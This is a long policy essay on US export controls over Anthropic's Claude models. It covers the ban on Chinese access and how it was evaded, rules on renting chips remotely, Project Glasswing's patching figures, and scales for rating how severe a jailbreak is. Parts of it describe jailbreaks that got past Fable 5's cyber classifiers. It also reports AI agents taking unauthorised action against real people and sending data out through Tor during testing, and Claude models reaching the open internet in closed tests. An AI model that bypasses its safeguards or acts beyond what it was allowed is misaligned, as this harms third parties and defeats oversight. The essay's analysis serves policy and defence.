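Anthropic's ban on using Claude from China gives some idea of how well a lasting restriction would work. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach, so a provider might have to compare many accounts to notice the campaign.

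Some barred companies reportedly had access without posing as ordinary consumers. The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Ant Financial had used Anthropic's programming agent "through workarounds". Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* also names ByteDance, and lists overseas subsidiaries, VPNs and cloud services such as Microsoft's among the alleged routes. A location check would miss a subsidiary in Singapore because its staff really are in Singapore.

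People can also reach a model through another company's product. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, Anthropic said in September that Chinese labs had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to send their customers' prompts to Claude and present its answers as their own. If so, some people in China may have used Claude without knowing it.

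Others bought access knowingly. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) describes brokers who resell account tokens, which let software use an account. A broker might open the account to resell access or use credentials stolen from a real customer. The use of stolen credentials is especially hard to detect because the account's name, payment history and identity check are all genuine.

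The broadest figures come from Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. *Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026) reports that customers whom Anthropic later found to have broken its rules provided about 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion of about $33 billion. These violations include any breach of a usage policy or commercial term, so the share from people evading the China ban is unknown. The figures also leave out customers whom Anthropic never caught. But they show that rule-breakers spent a lot of money on Claude before Anthropic identified them.

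Anthropic was actively enforcing its rules, banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of those appealed. That share can't be taken as the error rate for all bans, because people with fake accounts seldom have a reason to appeal and some wrongly banned customers leave without appealing. 袁 also describes a user in mainland China who kept an account for more than a year, until Anthropic closed it because its system had classified the user as under 18.

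### If someone steals the weights

None of these checks would matter to someone who had stolen the weights. The thief could run the model on other hardware, without Anthropic's classifiers or logs. A fraudulent account may last for days or months, but Anthropic couldn't switch off a stolen copy, so it would stay usable for as long as anyone kept it.

Export controls do little to prevent theft of a model, since a thief is already breaking the law. The provider's security matters much more. Barring foreign employees would reduce the number of people who could take a copy, but it would also exclude many trustworthy people and do nothing about an American insider or a hacker abroad.

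### The November rule's test of headquarters

In November 2026 the US government applied a different test to customers who rent advanced chips over the internet. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on shipping chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

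The rule applies the licence requirement to the chips, so it doesn't have to treat every use of a computer over the internet as an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule narrows BIS's earlier position on cloud access without entirely reversing it.

"A large amount" means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s.

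A company's headquarters is easier to check than a person's nationality. A company usually has one headquarters, which appears in public records and rarely moves. Few customers rent hundreds of advanced chips, and those that do usually negotiate a contract, so the seller has weeks to investigate them. The seller doesn't need to know each employee's nationality. The test also covers overseas subsidiaries that a location check would miss, because a Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary still has a parent in Beijing.

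The rule still leaves gaps. A Chinese lab could rent through a company that has no Chinese parent on paper but works for the lab under contract. It could also split its work among unconnected data centres, because the threshold applies to one centre or to several that share work over a network, according to Morrison Foerster. A lab that rented 11 million TPP at each of five such unconnected centres would have the equivalent of about 3,500 H100s without reaching the threshold. The government also exempted recommendation systems for online shops and social media, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

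A similar test for Fable 5 would have spared the British hospitals and Legion's Canadian developers, and still covered a Chinese lab's foreign subsidiaries. It would have done much less about the danger Lutnick named, because a Russian military intelligence officer with a personal account has no corporate parent to check, and an intelligence service can set up a front company in a friendly country.

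Anthropic now applies a test of this kind itself. Under a policy that took effect on November 12, it denies access to people and businesses in unsupported regions such as China, and to overseas companies controlled from those regions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). Some users said Anthropic closed their accounts after they verified their identity with a Chinese passport, while others kept theirs. Enforcement may be inconsistent, or the difference may reflect where the users live, since a Chinese citizen in London is not in an unsupported region.

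### Whether BIS could enforce such rules

BIS needs few people to enforce a total ban on a hosted model, because it can see whether the provider has switched the model off. Chips are much harder to police because they sit in data centres around the world, and an inspector who finds them still has to learn who is using them, which usually requires the operator's records.

The November rule therefore relies heavily on exporters and data centres to investigate their own customers. Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS can infer that awareness when a seller deliberately avoids asking questions, but proving this afterwards takes investigators and time. Data centres that already serve the restricted companies above the threshold have until about February 17, 2027, to get a licence, so BIS may receive many complicated applications at once.

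BIS may not be ready for this work. It has to enforce a rule that, according to its announcement, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote. Existing rules also seem to need more attention. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a House member was pressing for enforcement of a Biden-era rule requiring chipmakers to check their customers. US officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips.

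Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions a separate part of the rule, which requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It notes that the government hasn't published country-by-country evidence of diversion or shown how much new licences would achieve compared with better enforcement of existing ones. The criticism is fair because a licence requirement doesn't help BIS find smugglers who never apply.

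To check whether a selective ban on an AI model was working, BIS could try to audit the identity records behind millions of accounts, or it could accept the provider's own estimate of how many foreigners were still using the model. The provider would have a reason to keep that estimate low, and it wouldn't know about the people who had fooled its checks.

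## Is a delay of a few months worth having?

A delay of a few months is worth having if attackers have no equally good model and defenders keep access to theirs and use the time to fix software flaws. The June order did poorly on all three. A control on a model with no equal could do much better, although public figures on how quickly people repair software suggest that six months would still leave most flaws unfixed.

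### The case for a control that leaks

A control can be useful even if it only delays attackers from getting a dangerous ability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner opposes trying to keep such abilities from attackers permanently, because the cost of matching any given level of ability falls so fast. An ability that needs a world-class computing cluster often needs only a good gaming chip a couple of years later. She compares this to a world where a bomb needs less and less uranium, until the government has to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. But she values the delay before an ability spreads, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", because it gives people time to prepare for what they know attackers will soon be able to do.

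In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) compare restricted access to a quarantine, which helps only if someone is making a vaccine. China kept Covid out for about two years, but its vaccines were weaker than Western ones and many elderly people hadn't taken them, so a wave of deaths followed when the restrictions ended. Ee and Kraprayoon accept that restricting a model also delays its benefits and makes it harder for outsiders to check the developer's claims.

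Defenders of controls on AI chips make a similar argument. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Washington think tank FDD, says that controls "don't have to be leak-proof to work". Training a large model takes thousands of matching chips for weeks, while smugglers deliver small, irregular batches at high prices, so leaky controls still limit how much a Chinese lab can train.

This applies only partly to hosted models. A lab that wants to distil a model needs millions of answers, so closing half its accounts slows it down, but someone who wants to break into one company may need only one account for a week.

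### What CoCom delayed

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc through CoCom, but restricted goods kept getting through. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom's lessons for controls on China, cites two assessments of its effect. Philip Hanson, who studied how the Soviet Union acquired Western technology, concluded that the embargo "probably" helped to delay Soviet military progress. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who directed the US Defense Department's export controls, estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. But Mountain was judging his own programme, and the CIA soon revealed that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits.

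The study gives more weight to the Soviet economy, which could obtain foreign technology but was bad at absorbing and spreading it. If that is right, CoCom's record makes controls on AI models look more effective than they are likely to be. A Soviet factory might have needed years to make good use of a smuggled machine, but someone who gains access to a hosted model can use it the same day.

Even with machines, one leak could do a lot of damage. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway broke CoCom's rules by selling the Soviets advanced milling machinery, and in 1987 US analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had much quieter propellers, which made them harder for NATO to track.

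Some of CoCom's other problems grew with time. US officials widened the controls from finished products to the know-how behind them. A 1976 report argued for controlling computers in ordinary commercial use because they would improve the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology. The US government also applied its rules to companies in allied countries, which caused political crises. A control that ended after six months would be over before most of this could happen, but Lutnick's letter had no end date.

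### The arithmetic of a head start

Suppose a new model can find serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders who have the model fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month. After six months they have fixed 1 − 0.9^6, or about 47%. If the control also cuts off defenders and their rate halves to 5%, they fix about 26% in six months and need twelve months to reach 46%. Halving the repair rate therefore reduces the number of flaws fixed by about as much as halving the delay would.

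These rates are invented, but they show how much the value of a control depends on what attackers already have:

| Situation during the six months | Fixed before attackers get the ability | Fixed after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Control works on attackers, and defenders keep access | 47% | 47% |
| Control works on attackers, but defenders lose access | 26% | 26% |
| Attackers already have an equal model, and defenders lose access | 0% | 26% |
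| No control, so both sides have the model | 0% | 47% |

Even a clumsy control that shuts out both attackers and defenders gives defenders a head start, because without it attackers would begin while every flaw was still unpatched. But if attackers already have an equally capable model, cutting off defenders only does harm.

The model overestimates the benefit of a delay in at least two ways. First, programmers keep adding flaws. If they add 30 at the end of each month, 672 are left after six months instead of 531. Second, an attacker needs only one flaw to get in. If a hospital's software has three of the flaws and defenders have a 47% chance of fixing each, the chance that they fix all three is about 10%, assuming the repairs are independent. However, defenders can start with the most dangerous flaws, so fixing 47% of them could prevent more than 47% of the harm.

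### What Project Glasswing fixed

Project Glasswing is the best real test of such a head start. Anthropic began the project on April 7, 2026, about two months before selling Fable 5 to the public. According to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026), about 50 partners used Mythos Preview to scan their own code and had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June.

Some large companies seem to have used the time well. Anthropic reported that a release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Both examples come from Anthropic, which runs the project, and nobody outside can measure the overall effect. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the public counts leave out flaws that partners find and fix in their own software.

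The public counts cover open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself, and they are much less encouraging. By May 22 Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 97, according to the project's dashboard as quoted by Openwall (2026). By November 2 the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) showed 5,087 reported and 629 patched. Those were still the latest totals on November 30, when EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) repeated them.

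Maintainers therefore patched 532 flaws in 164 days, or about 99 a month. That monthly rate is 6.6% of the 1,499 reported flaws that were open in May, but 2.2% of the 4,458 open in November. At those rates, maintainers would patch between 13% and 34% of the flaws in six months, compared with 47% in the invented example.

The number of patches per month stayed fairly steady while the number of open reports tripled. This suggests that maintainers have limited time and that more reports don't lead to many more repairs. At 99 patches a month, they would need almost four years to fix the flaws open in November, even if Anthropic never reported another. Anthropic says the bottleneck is people's capacity to check and report flaws and to design and deploy patches.

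The security company VulnCheck counts only 217 fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), with just 15 added between early September and November. It counts the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, a separate public list of individual flaws. Cornelißen points out that the dashboard's 629 includes any fix a maintainer has released, whether or not the maintainer answered Anthropic's report. The dashboard's count rose by 208 over roughly the same two months, from the 421 reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). The dashboard's figure is probably closer to the true number of repairs, though VulnCheck is right that Anthropic's records are hard to reconcile.

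Some of the unpatched reports may not need a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without an outside check and warns that they may include false alarms. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and maintainers rated 51.3% that way. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor. Maintainers may therefore be fixing serious flaws faster than the totals suggest, but they also spend part of their limited time on reports that turn out not to be security flaws.

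Waiting is also risky because other people find the same flaws. VulnCheck reports that the number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 between September and November. Some of these may repeat Anthropic's own reports, but Garrity had already found 18 flaws that maintainers patched before Anthropic told them. If other defenders can find these flaws independently, attackers probably can too.

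### From a patch to a safer hospital

A patch protects nobody until people install it, and many organisations are slow to do so. The US government keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws in it, down from 38% a year earlier, according to CyberScoop's account of a Verizon study of more than 13,000 organisations. The median time to fully patch one rose from 32 days to 43. In any given month, close to 40% of the organisations in a Moody's analysis had left such a flaw open for more than 45 days, according to SecureWorld's *Corporate Perimeter Hygiene Lags Behind AI Threats, Report Shows*.

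Attackers can be much quicker. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reports that one attacker built a working attack nine hours after a critical flaw was disclosed. Publishing a patch can therefore increase the danger for anyone who hasn't installed it. The experts Axios interviewed expected attackers' use of automation to outpace defenders' gains from AI for the next two to three years. A six-month delay would cover only part of that period.

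### Eighteen days in June

The June order met the first condition only in part. Attackers had substitutes that could find simple flaws, but the Mythos models were ahead at complete attacks, so a delay could still have been useful there.

Defenders lost access to Mythos 5. Even the trusted organisations on Lutnick's list went without it for two weeks, though they could still use weaker models. Garrity notes that Anthropic didn't update its ledger between May 22 and early September, so it can't show whether repairs slowed in June.

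Eighteen days was also very little time to repair other people's software. If defenders fixed 10% of the flaws a month, they would have fixed about 6% in that time, and at 5% a month about 3%. Organisations in the Verizon study typically took 43 days to patch one known flaw, much longer than the order lasted.

The order seems easier to justify as a pause for Anthropic to repair its own safeguards, since 18 days was enough to train a classifier against Amazon's bypass. But this can't justify cutting off the Mythos 5 partners, who were using a version without those cyber safeguards. If officials were worried about who some of the partners were, they could have suspended only those partners and let the others keep patching.

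### A model with no equal

The delay argument is much stronger for a model that can do something no other model can. Suppose a developer builds one that can reliably take over well-defended networks, and free models need eight months to match it, roughly the lag Ee and Kraprayoon expect. If vetted defenders keep access and fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month, they will have fixed 57% by the time free models catch up. At the rates from Anthropic's dashboard, they will have fixed 16% to 42%.

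Even 16% could be worth having if it included the worst flaws in power grids and water systems. But the head start could be shorter than planned. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reported in July that, by most assessments, China either already had models with these cyber abilities or would develop them in slightly less than a year. Toner warns that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, which would end the delay.

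A government can get more from the delay if it speeds up repairs as well as holding attackers back. Raising the repair rate from 5% to 10% a month helps about as much as extending the delay from six months to twelve, and it doesn't depend on keeping every attacker out. In August Anthropic put $35 million in credits into a fund for open-source security, according to TNW (2026). Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to pay for engineers to work inside hospitals, utilities and ports, because these organisations often can't use a model to improve their security without help.

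How much delay a legal control adds also depends on what the developer would have done without it. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview voluntarily, so a control that allowed the same partners access would have added little delay. A control would add much more if the developer planned to sell the model to everyone.

### Do cut-offs teach other countries to build their own?

Each cut-off gives foreign governments a reason to stop relying on American technology, so a control that works once could make later ones less effective. The chip controls offer some evidence for this. After the United States cut Huawei off from American chips and other technology, the company developed its own operating system, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* says the company came back "arguably stronger". Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says that the Chinese lab DeepSeek responded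 to limited computing power by making its models more efficient.

Defenders of the controls reply that China was going to build its own chip industry anyway. FDD notes that Beijing set up a national fund for the industry in 2014 and made self-sufficiency an official goal in 2015, while the US controls began to take shape only after 2019. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra describes China's approach as "buy it until you can make it". He thinks that almost nothing could stop China from building its own industry, and that the useful question is how far ahead the United States can stay in the meantime. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate, on Anthropic's behalf, that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, so it benefits from these controls.

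The dates show that the controls didn't start China's drive for self-sufficiency, but not whether they sped it up. FDD also notes that Chinese state guidance warned against relying on American chips even after Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China in August 2025. FDD takes this as proof that Beijing would never have accepted dependence, but the warning could equally mean that Beijing had learned from being cut off before.

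The evidence about China is also a poor guide to Britain or Canada, which had much less reason to expect Washington to cut them off. In April 2026, Chatham House warned that American unpredictability gave friendly countries a reason to be careful about relying on AI they didn't control. Six weeks later, Lutnick's letter cut off customers in all those countries. Suppose a few of these governments respond by funding labs that publish their weights, and those labs match each new American model a month sooner than anyone would have otherwise. Attackers would then gain more time from the first matching model than they lost in June.

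## What do access controls do to safety and security research?

Access controls based on nationality shut out many of the people who find and repair weaknesses in American AI models. The June order barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from the models they were protecting. A White House request apparently kept British government testers away from a newer model for almost six weeks in the autumn. The June order also led to a repaired classifier and closer cooperation between Anthropic and US officials, but the repair made Fable 5 less useful to defenders.

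### Anthropic's own researchers

In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its safeguards. Lutnick's letter then barred any foreign persons among them from using the model. Those staff could presumably still write code for a new classifier, but someone else had to send prompts to Fable 5 and check which ones got through.

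Anthropic hasn't published how many employees lost access. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading labs are foreign-born. They also cite the think tank MacroPolo, which found that over two-thirds of the leading AI researchers in the US had trained abroad. They conclude that banning foreign nationals from access keeps most of the labs' engineers from using the labs' best models.

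Neither figure measures who is a foreign person under export law, so that conclusion goes too far. Many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the ban didn't cover. An American with a British degree also counts as trained abroad. If 70% of a lab's technical staff were foreign-born and half of those had citizenship or permanent residence, the ban would cover 35% of the staff. The half is a guess, but losing even a third of a specialist team would hurt the lab's research.

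On June 26, after 14 days, Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. He didn't mention any change to the restrictions on Fable 5 in his letter, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Foreign staff were therefore formally allowed to use the version with fewer safeguards, but not the one whose safeguards needed repair. This may have mattered little in practice, since both versions run on the same underlying model.

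Anthropic finished the new classifier by June 30, and there is no public evidence that missing staff delayed it. A lasting ban would be much more damaging. Rozenshtein argues that American labs would then find it very difficult to recruit from abroad.

### Testers outside the United States

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which developed a jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours, gets better access to models than customers do. As a trusted partner, it can have a developer's cyber classifiers switched off to measure what the underlying model can do. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in 2025 that government researchers had received models at several stages of development, along with early safeguards and classifier data. Their findings led Anthropic to change its defences. Testing before release is especially useful because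 the developer can still change the safeguards before anyone can misuse the model.

Under a nationality rule, giving a London institute this access requires a licence. The rule also affects American universities, where a professor would have to keep the model away from her foreign doctoral students or apply for licences for them. Independent academics usually work with the public version of a model, so they lost access to Fable 5 in June along with everyone else. Anyone who wanted to repeat an experiment on it had to wait 19 days.

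No tester appears to have said publicly that the June order ended a particular test. Anthropic wrote on June 30 that expert safety researchers were still looking for jailbreaks in Fable 5, so some testing continued. UK AISI listed no work on Fable 5 or Mythos 5 in its dated posts from those weeks, but it often publishes results long after the tests. By late July it was testing Mythos 5.

The institute could study Chinese models throughout. In July it reported that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Officials need comparisons like this to judge whether a control on one model can achieve anything. But foreign testers can't make the comparison if the control covers them, because they can't use the American model.

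British testers lost access again when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without first giving it to the institute, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable US organisations did get access. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called this a "worrying precedent" and said that the institute had more capacity overall than CAISI.

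A likely explanation emerged later that month. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. An official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure first. The request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which had all launched on September 22, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

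This was a request, not an export control, but it had much the same effect on the institute. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) recounts that the request ended in October, when the administration reversed its position after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. By then the institute had gone about 40 days without Mythos 5.1. A university laboratory in the same position would not have a minister to lobby for it.

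US officials have some reason to care who tests an unguarded model. On July 28 the institute noticed data leaving one of its systems through the Tor anonymity network. It had switched off the models' cyber classifiers and given the models internet access, and AI agents had then taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute published an account of the incident and later tightened its security. The US government could reasonably object if a foreign laboratory ran such tests carelessly. But an American laboratory could make the same mistake, so this would be a reason to inspect how any laboratory runs its tests.

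The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited even longer than the British. It began testing Mythos 5 only in September, about two months after Lutnick had withdrawn the controls, and it still didn't have Mythos 5.1. On June 30 Anthropic had said it was still coordinating with the US government to restore access for its international partners. Lifting the licence requirement therefore didn't automatically restore access for foreign testers and defenders.

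Even without a nationality rule, nobody has settled how much access testers should get. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate access" without defining it. RUSI argues that outside testers will need more access as models improve.

### Who has a reason to report a jailbreak?

After June, anyone who found a jailbreak had to consider that reporting it might take the model off the market. Suppose a cloud company earns $2 million a day from reselling a model and thinks a report has a 5% chance of causing an 18-day shutdown. Reporting then has an expected cost of 0.05 × 18 × $2 million, or $1.8 million. A rival developer has the opposite incentive, because it would gain customers from a shutdown.

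Amazon was in roughly the cloud company's position, since it had invested in Anthropic and sold access to Fable 5. It still told Anthropic and the government about the bypass, which is some evidence that companies will report against their own interest. But Amazon didn't know that the government would respond with an export control, and the next company to find a jailbreak will know about that response. No public evidence shows that a competitor reported Fable 5 to win Anthropic's customers.

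Lutnick's letter also made no exception for people who find and fix flaws, unlike the post-2017 Wassenaar rules on intrusion software. A foreign researcher who wanted to help Anthropic confirm a jailbreak would have needed a licence to use the model.

Anthropic tried to encourage reporting when Fable 5 returned. It opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform through which companies receive and often pay for reports of security flaws, and invited researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks. It also said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. But Anthropic also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks, so reporting one could still lead officials to shut the model down. Anthropic's proposed severity scale might reduce that risk if officials agreed to follow it.

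Developers also have a reason not to invite more people to attack their models, because they will learn of more jailbreaks and each could become grounds for a shutdown. In October President Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). This duty makes it riskier for companies to hide the problems they know about, but it doesn't make them search harder for new ones.

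Nobody has published counts of jailbreak reports from before and after June, so it is unclear whether the order discouraged them. Some disclosure continued, as AISI described its own accident and Anthropic published a review in September of four cases in which Claude models reached the open internet during supposedly closed tests. However, these were accidents during testing, and publishing them carried less risk of a shutdown than reporting a jailbreak of a model on sale might.

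### What the new classifier costs defenders

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, because this makes jailbreaks less useful. Suppose a classifier gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100, requests above 70 are harmful, and a jailbreak lowers a request's score by 20 points. If the classifier blocks scores of 60 or more, a harmful request that should score 75 scores 55 and gets through. If it blocks scores of 30 or more, it still blocks that request, and the jailbreak unlocks only requests that should score below 50, none of which are harmful.

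The wider margin also blocks honest users whose requests score between 30 and 59. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It said it accepted the false alarms to make the model's other abilities widely available. In this view, the alternative was keeping the model from the public.

The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags ordinary coding requests more often, though Anthropic didn't say by how much. Even a low error rate can affect many people, because almost all requests come from people who aren't attackers. Suppose one coding request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and the classifier blocks 99% of attackers' requests and 2% of everyone else's. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 from attackers and about 20,000 from other people, or roughly 200 harmless requests for each harmful one.

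When a request to Fable 5 is blocked, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. A programmer with a simple bug may hardly notice, but a defender who needs Fable 5 for a harder problem loses the extra ability she is paying for.

Katie Moussouris had predicted this problem just after the shutdown, when she wrote for Luta Security that nobody could remove the behaviour in Amazon's report without making the model worse at fixing bugs and checking patches. Defenders need a model to repair a file, explain why the repair matters and write a test to confirm that it works, and Amazon's researchers had asked for much the same things. After the model returned, she argued in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the new classifier was interfering with defenders' daily work. She pointed out that most organisations would never qualify for Mythos 5, which would let them avoid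 the problem.

Moussouris was right about the direction of the effect, and Anthropic admits it, but neither has shown how large it is. One of her examples is a question about bee flatulence that set off a different classifier, the one for biological weapons. She also quotes Anthropic's description of an earlier guardrail prototype that refused too many harmless questions, but Anthropic considered it impractical to deploy. An independent test could measure the effect by giving the old and new classifiers the same few thousand ordinary coding tasks and counting how many each one blocks.

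She also warned that other American developers would tighten their safeguards to avoid becoming the next target. If they do, defenders who switch from Fable 5 to another American model will get similar refusals, while attackers can use an open-weight model without a classifier.

The security professionals' open letter made a related argument before the new classifier existed. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, led the group, which sent the letter to Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross on June 14, according to SC Media. The signatories wrote that Fable 5's safeguards were so strict that they had become a "source of humor" among security workers on launch day. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos said a user couldn't give Fable the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask it to find every security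 bug. He said only the Mythos models could turn demonstrations of flaws into fully autonomous attacks.

Stamos's distinction supports keeping Fable 5 available and having some control over who uses Mythos 5. The June order was a poor version of that control because it also cut off vetted defenders. Wingrove and Metz report that about 200 firms had access to Mythos in early June, and Lutnick's list of June 26 covered just over 100 US companies and agencies. Shashank Joshi, a journalist at The Economist, wrote that a US official had told him the order also cut off the NSA's red teams, which attack the agency's own networks to find weaknesses before an enemy does, because they had been using Mythos through Project Glasswing.

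### What the government gained in 18 days

The order did benefit research in some ways. Anthropic had considered Amazon's bypass a borderline case that exposed only routine defensive work, so without the order it might have blocked the bypass later or not at all. CAISI's researchers got to test the safeguards before and after the repair, and Anthropic had to answer their objections before it could sell the model again.

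Anthropic's promises about future models may matter more. It agreed to give designated US agencies expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also agreed to assign technical staff to work with government testers, provide computing power for their research, and share new safeguards and reports on misuse. Government testers who have worked with a model's safeguards for months should be able to judge a jailbreak report much faster than officials did on June 12.

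It is hard to know how much of this required a shutdown. Anthropic had worked with US agencies on testing before release for nearly two years, and the June 2 executive order had already set up a voluntary scheme for early access. The shutdown probably made Anthropic offer more, and sooner. But the promises are to the US government, so they don't directly help testers in London or independent academics. They may also have made it easier for officials to decide who else gets access. By mid-July, Constantin (2026) was reporting in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration was choosing which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

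### Restricting the research itself

A government could go beyond restricting access to a model and ask developers to stop certain research with it. For example, if an American company's model found a serious weakness in a widely used encryption method, officials might ask the company to pause its work on encryption.

The case for secrecy is stronger here than it was with "fix this code". A company can often patch a bug in its own program within days, but a weak encryption method may be built into thousands of products and take years to replace everywhere. Someone who learned of a serious weakness during those years could read a great deal of private traffic. Keeping the details within a small team makes a leak less likely.

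But stopping the research wouldn't remove the weakness, and a lab in another country might find it anyway. An agency such as the NSA would also have mixed interests, since it protects American communications and reads foreign ones. It might want to keep a weakness secret for longer than the people whose data depends on the fix would.

Continuing the research but limiting who sees the results therefore seems better than pausing it, as long as the people who maintain encryption standards can see them. If a foreign lab's model finds the same weakness six months later, the maintainers will have had six months to start replacing the broken method. If the research had been paused, they might first learn of the weakness from an attack.

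## What could be controlled instead?

When several models share a weakness, the most helpful measures either cover all of them or don't depend on the model at all. A minimum standard for every developer's safeguards would make it harder to switch to a poorly guarded model, and fixing a software flaw protects against every model that can find it. Limiting access to vetted users and reviewing a model before release can be worthwhile when no other model matches it, but these measures do almost nothing about a free model that anyone can download.

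### Scoring a jailbreak before acting on it

When Lutnick sent his letter, officials and Anthropic had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic's draft severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, is meant to provide one.

Anthropic proposes scoring jailbreaks on four criteria. Capability gain is how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. Breadth is how many hacking tasks it works for. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and prompting skill someone needs to turn it into an attack, and discoverability is how easily attackers can get hold of it. The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. The scorer can then raise the level, for example if the jailbreak has no quick fix, but can't lower it.

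Writing for CNAS on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline, Ben Hayum proposed a different scale that rates jailbreaks on four measures. Universality is whether a jailbreak works for one prompt, for many in one field or across several fields. Depth is whether it works only in a single exchange or also in long tasks that the model carries out on its own. Unlocks is how dangerous the answers are, and diffusion is how many people could obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

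The table rates Amazon's bypass and an imagined jailbreak on both scales. The imagined jailbreak unlocks everything Mythos 5 can do, but only one team of testers knows about it. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Scale | Criterion | Amazon's bypass | Imagined universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capability gain | Zero, if Anthropic's tests of other models are right | Highest score |
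| Anthropic | Breadth | Low: several flaws, but mainly finding and fixing them | High |
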